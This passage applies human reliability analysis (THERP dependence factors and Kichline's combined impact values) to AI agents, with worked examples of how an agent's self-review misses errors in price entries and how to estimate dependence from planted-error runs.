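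A modest number of runs gives a useful estimate. In the earlier invented example, with 100 runs of each kind and a = 0.40, the 95% interval is about 0.28 to 0.52, and four times as many runs would halve its width. Waiting for natural errors would take far more runs, because an agent that errs at a step 1% of the time needs about 10,000 runs to produce 100 first errors.

Kichline and colleagues offer a way to keep the sources of dependence apart. In their quick screening method, each way in which the first failure could affect the second gets an impact value d. The analyst then combines these values with k:

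P = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

With one source, this is THERP's equation with d in place of a, because 1 − (1 − k)(1 − d) equals d + (1 − d)k. With several sources, a = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)… For an agent, d₁ could stand for a wrong figure in the context and d₂ for a damaged file. If planting each alone gave d₁ = 0.2 and d₂ = 0.3, the formula would predict a = 0.44 for the two together. An experimenter could test this by planting both.

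Without measurements, high dependence is a reasonable assumption for any step meant to catch an earlier error. It lies near the top of the estimates from ordinary runs. Suppose an agent enters a wrong price in 2% of orders, and its own review would miss 5% of wrong prices if the two steps were independent. With independent steps, 1 order in 1,000 goes out with a wrong price. Under high dependence, the review misses 52.5% of the agent's errors, and about 1 order in 95 goes out with a wrong price. If the review covers only the agent's notes and not the invoice, complete dependence is the safer assumption, and the figure becomes 1 in 50. Two of Wu and colleagues' three results for small models that checked their own work, 0.76 and 0.91, also lie well above high dependence.

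Assuming high dependence is too optimistic when every step has to succeed. If an agent enters ten prices and gets each wrong 2% of the time, independence gives an 82% chance that all ten are right. High dependence between neighbouring entries gives 90%, because it concentrates the errors in fewer orders. An analyst without data should assume independence for the ten entries and high dependence for the review.
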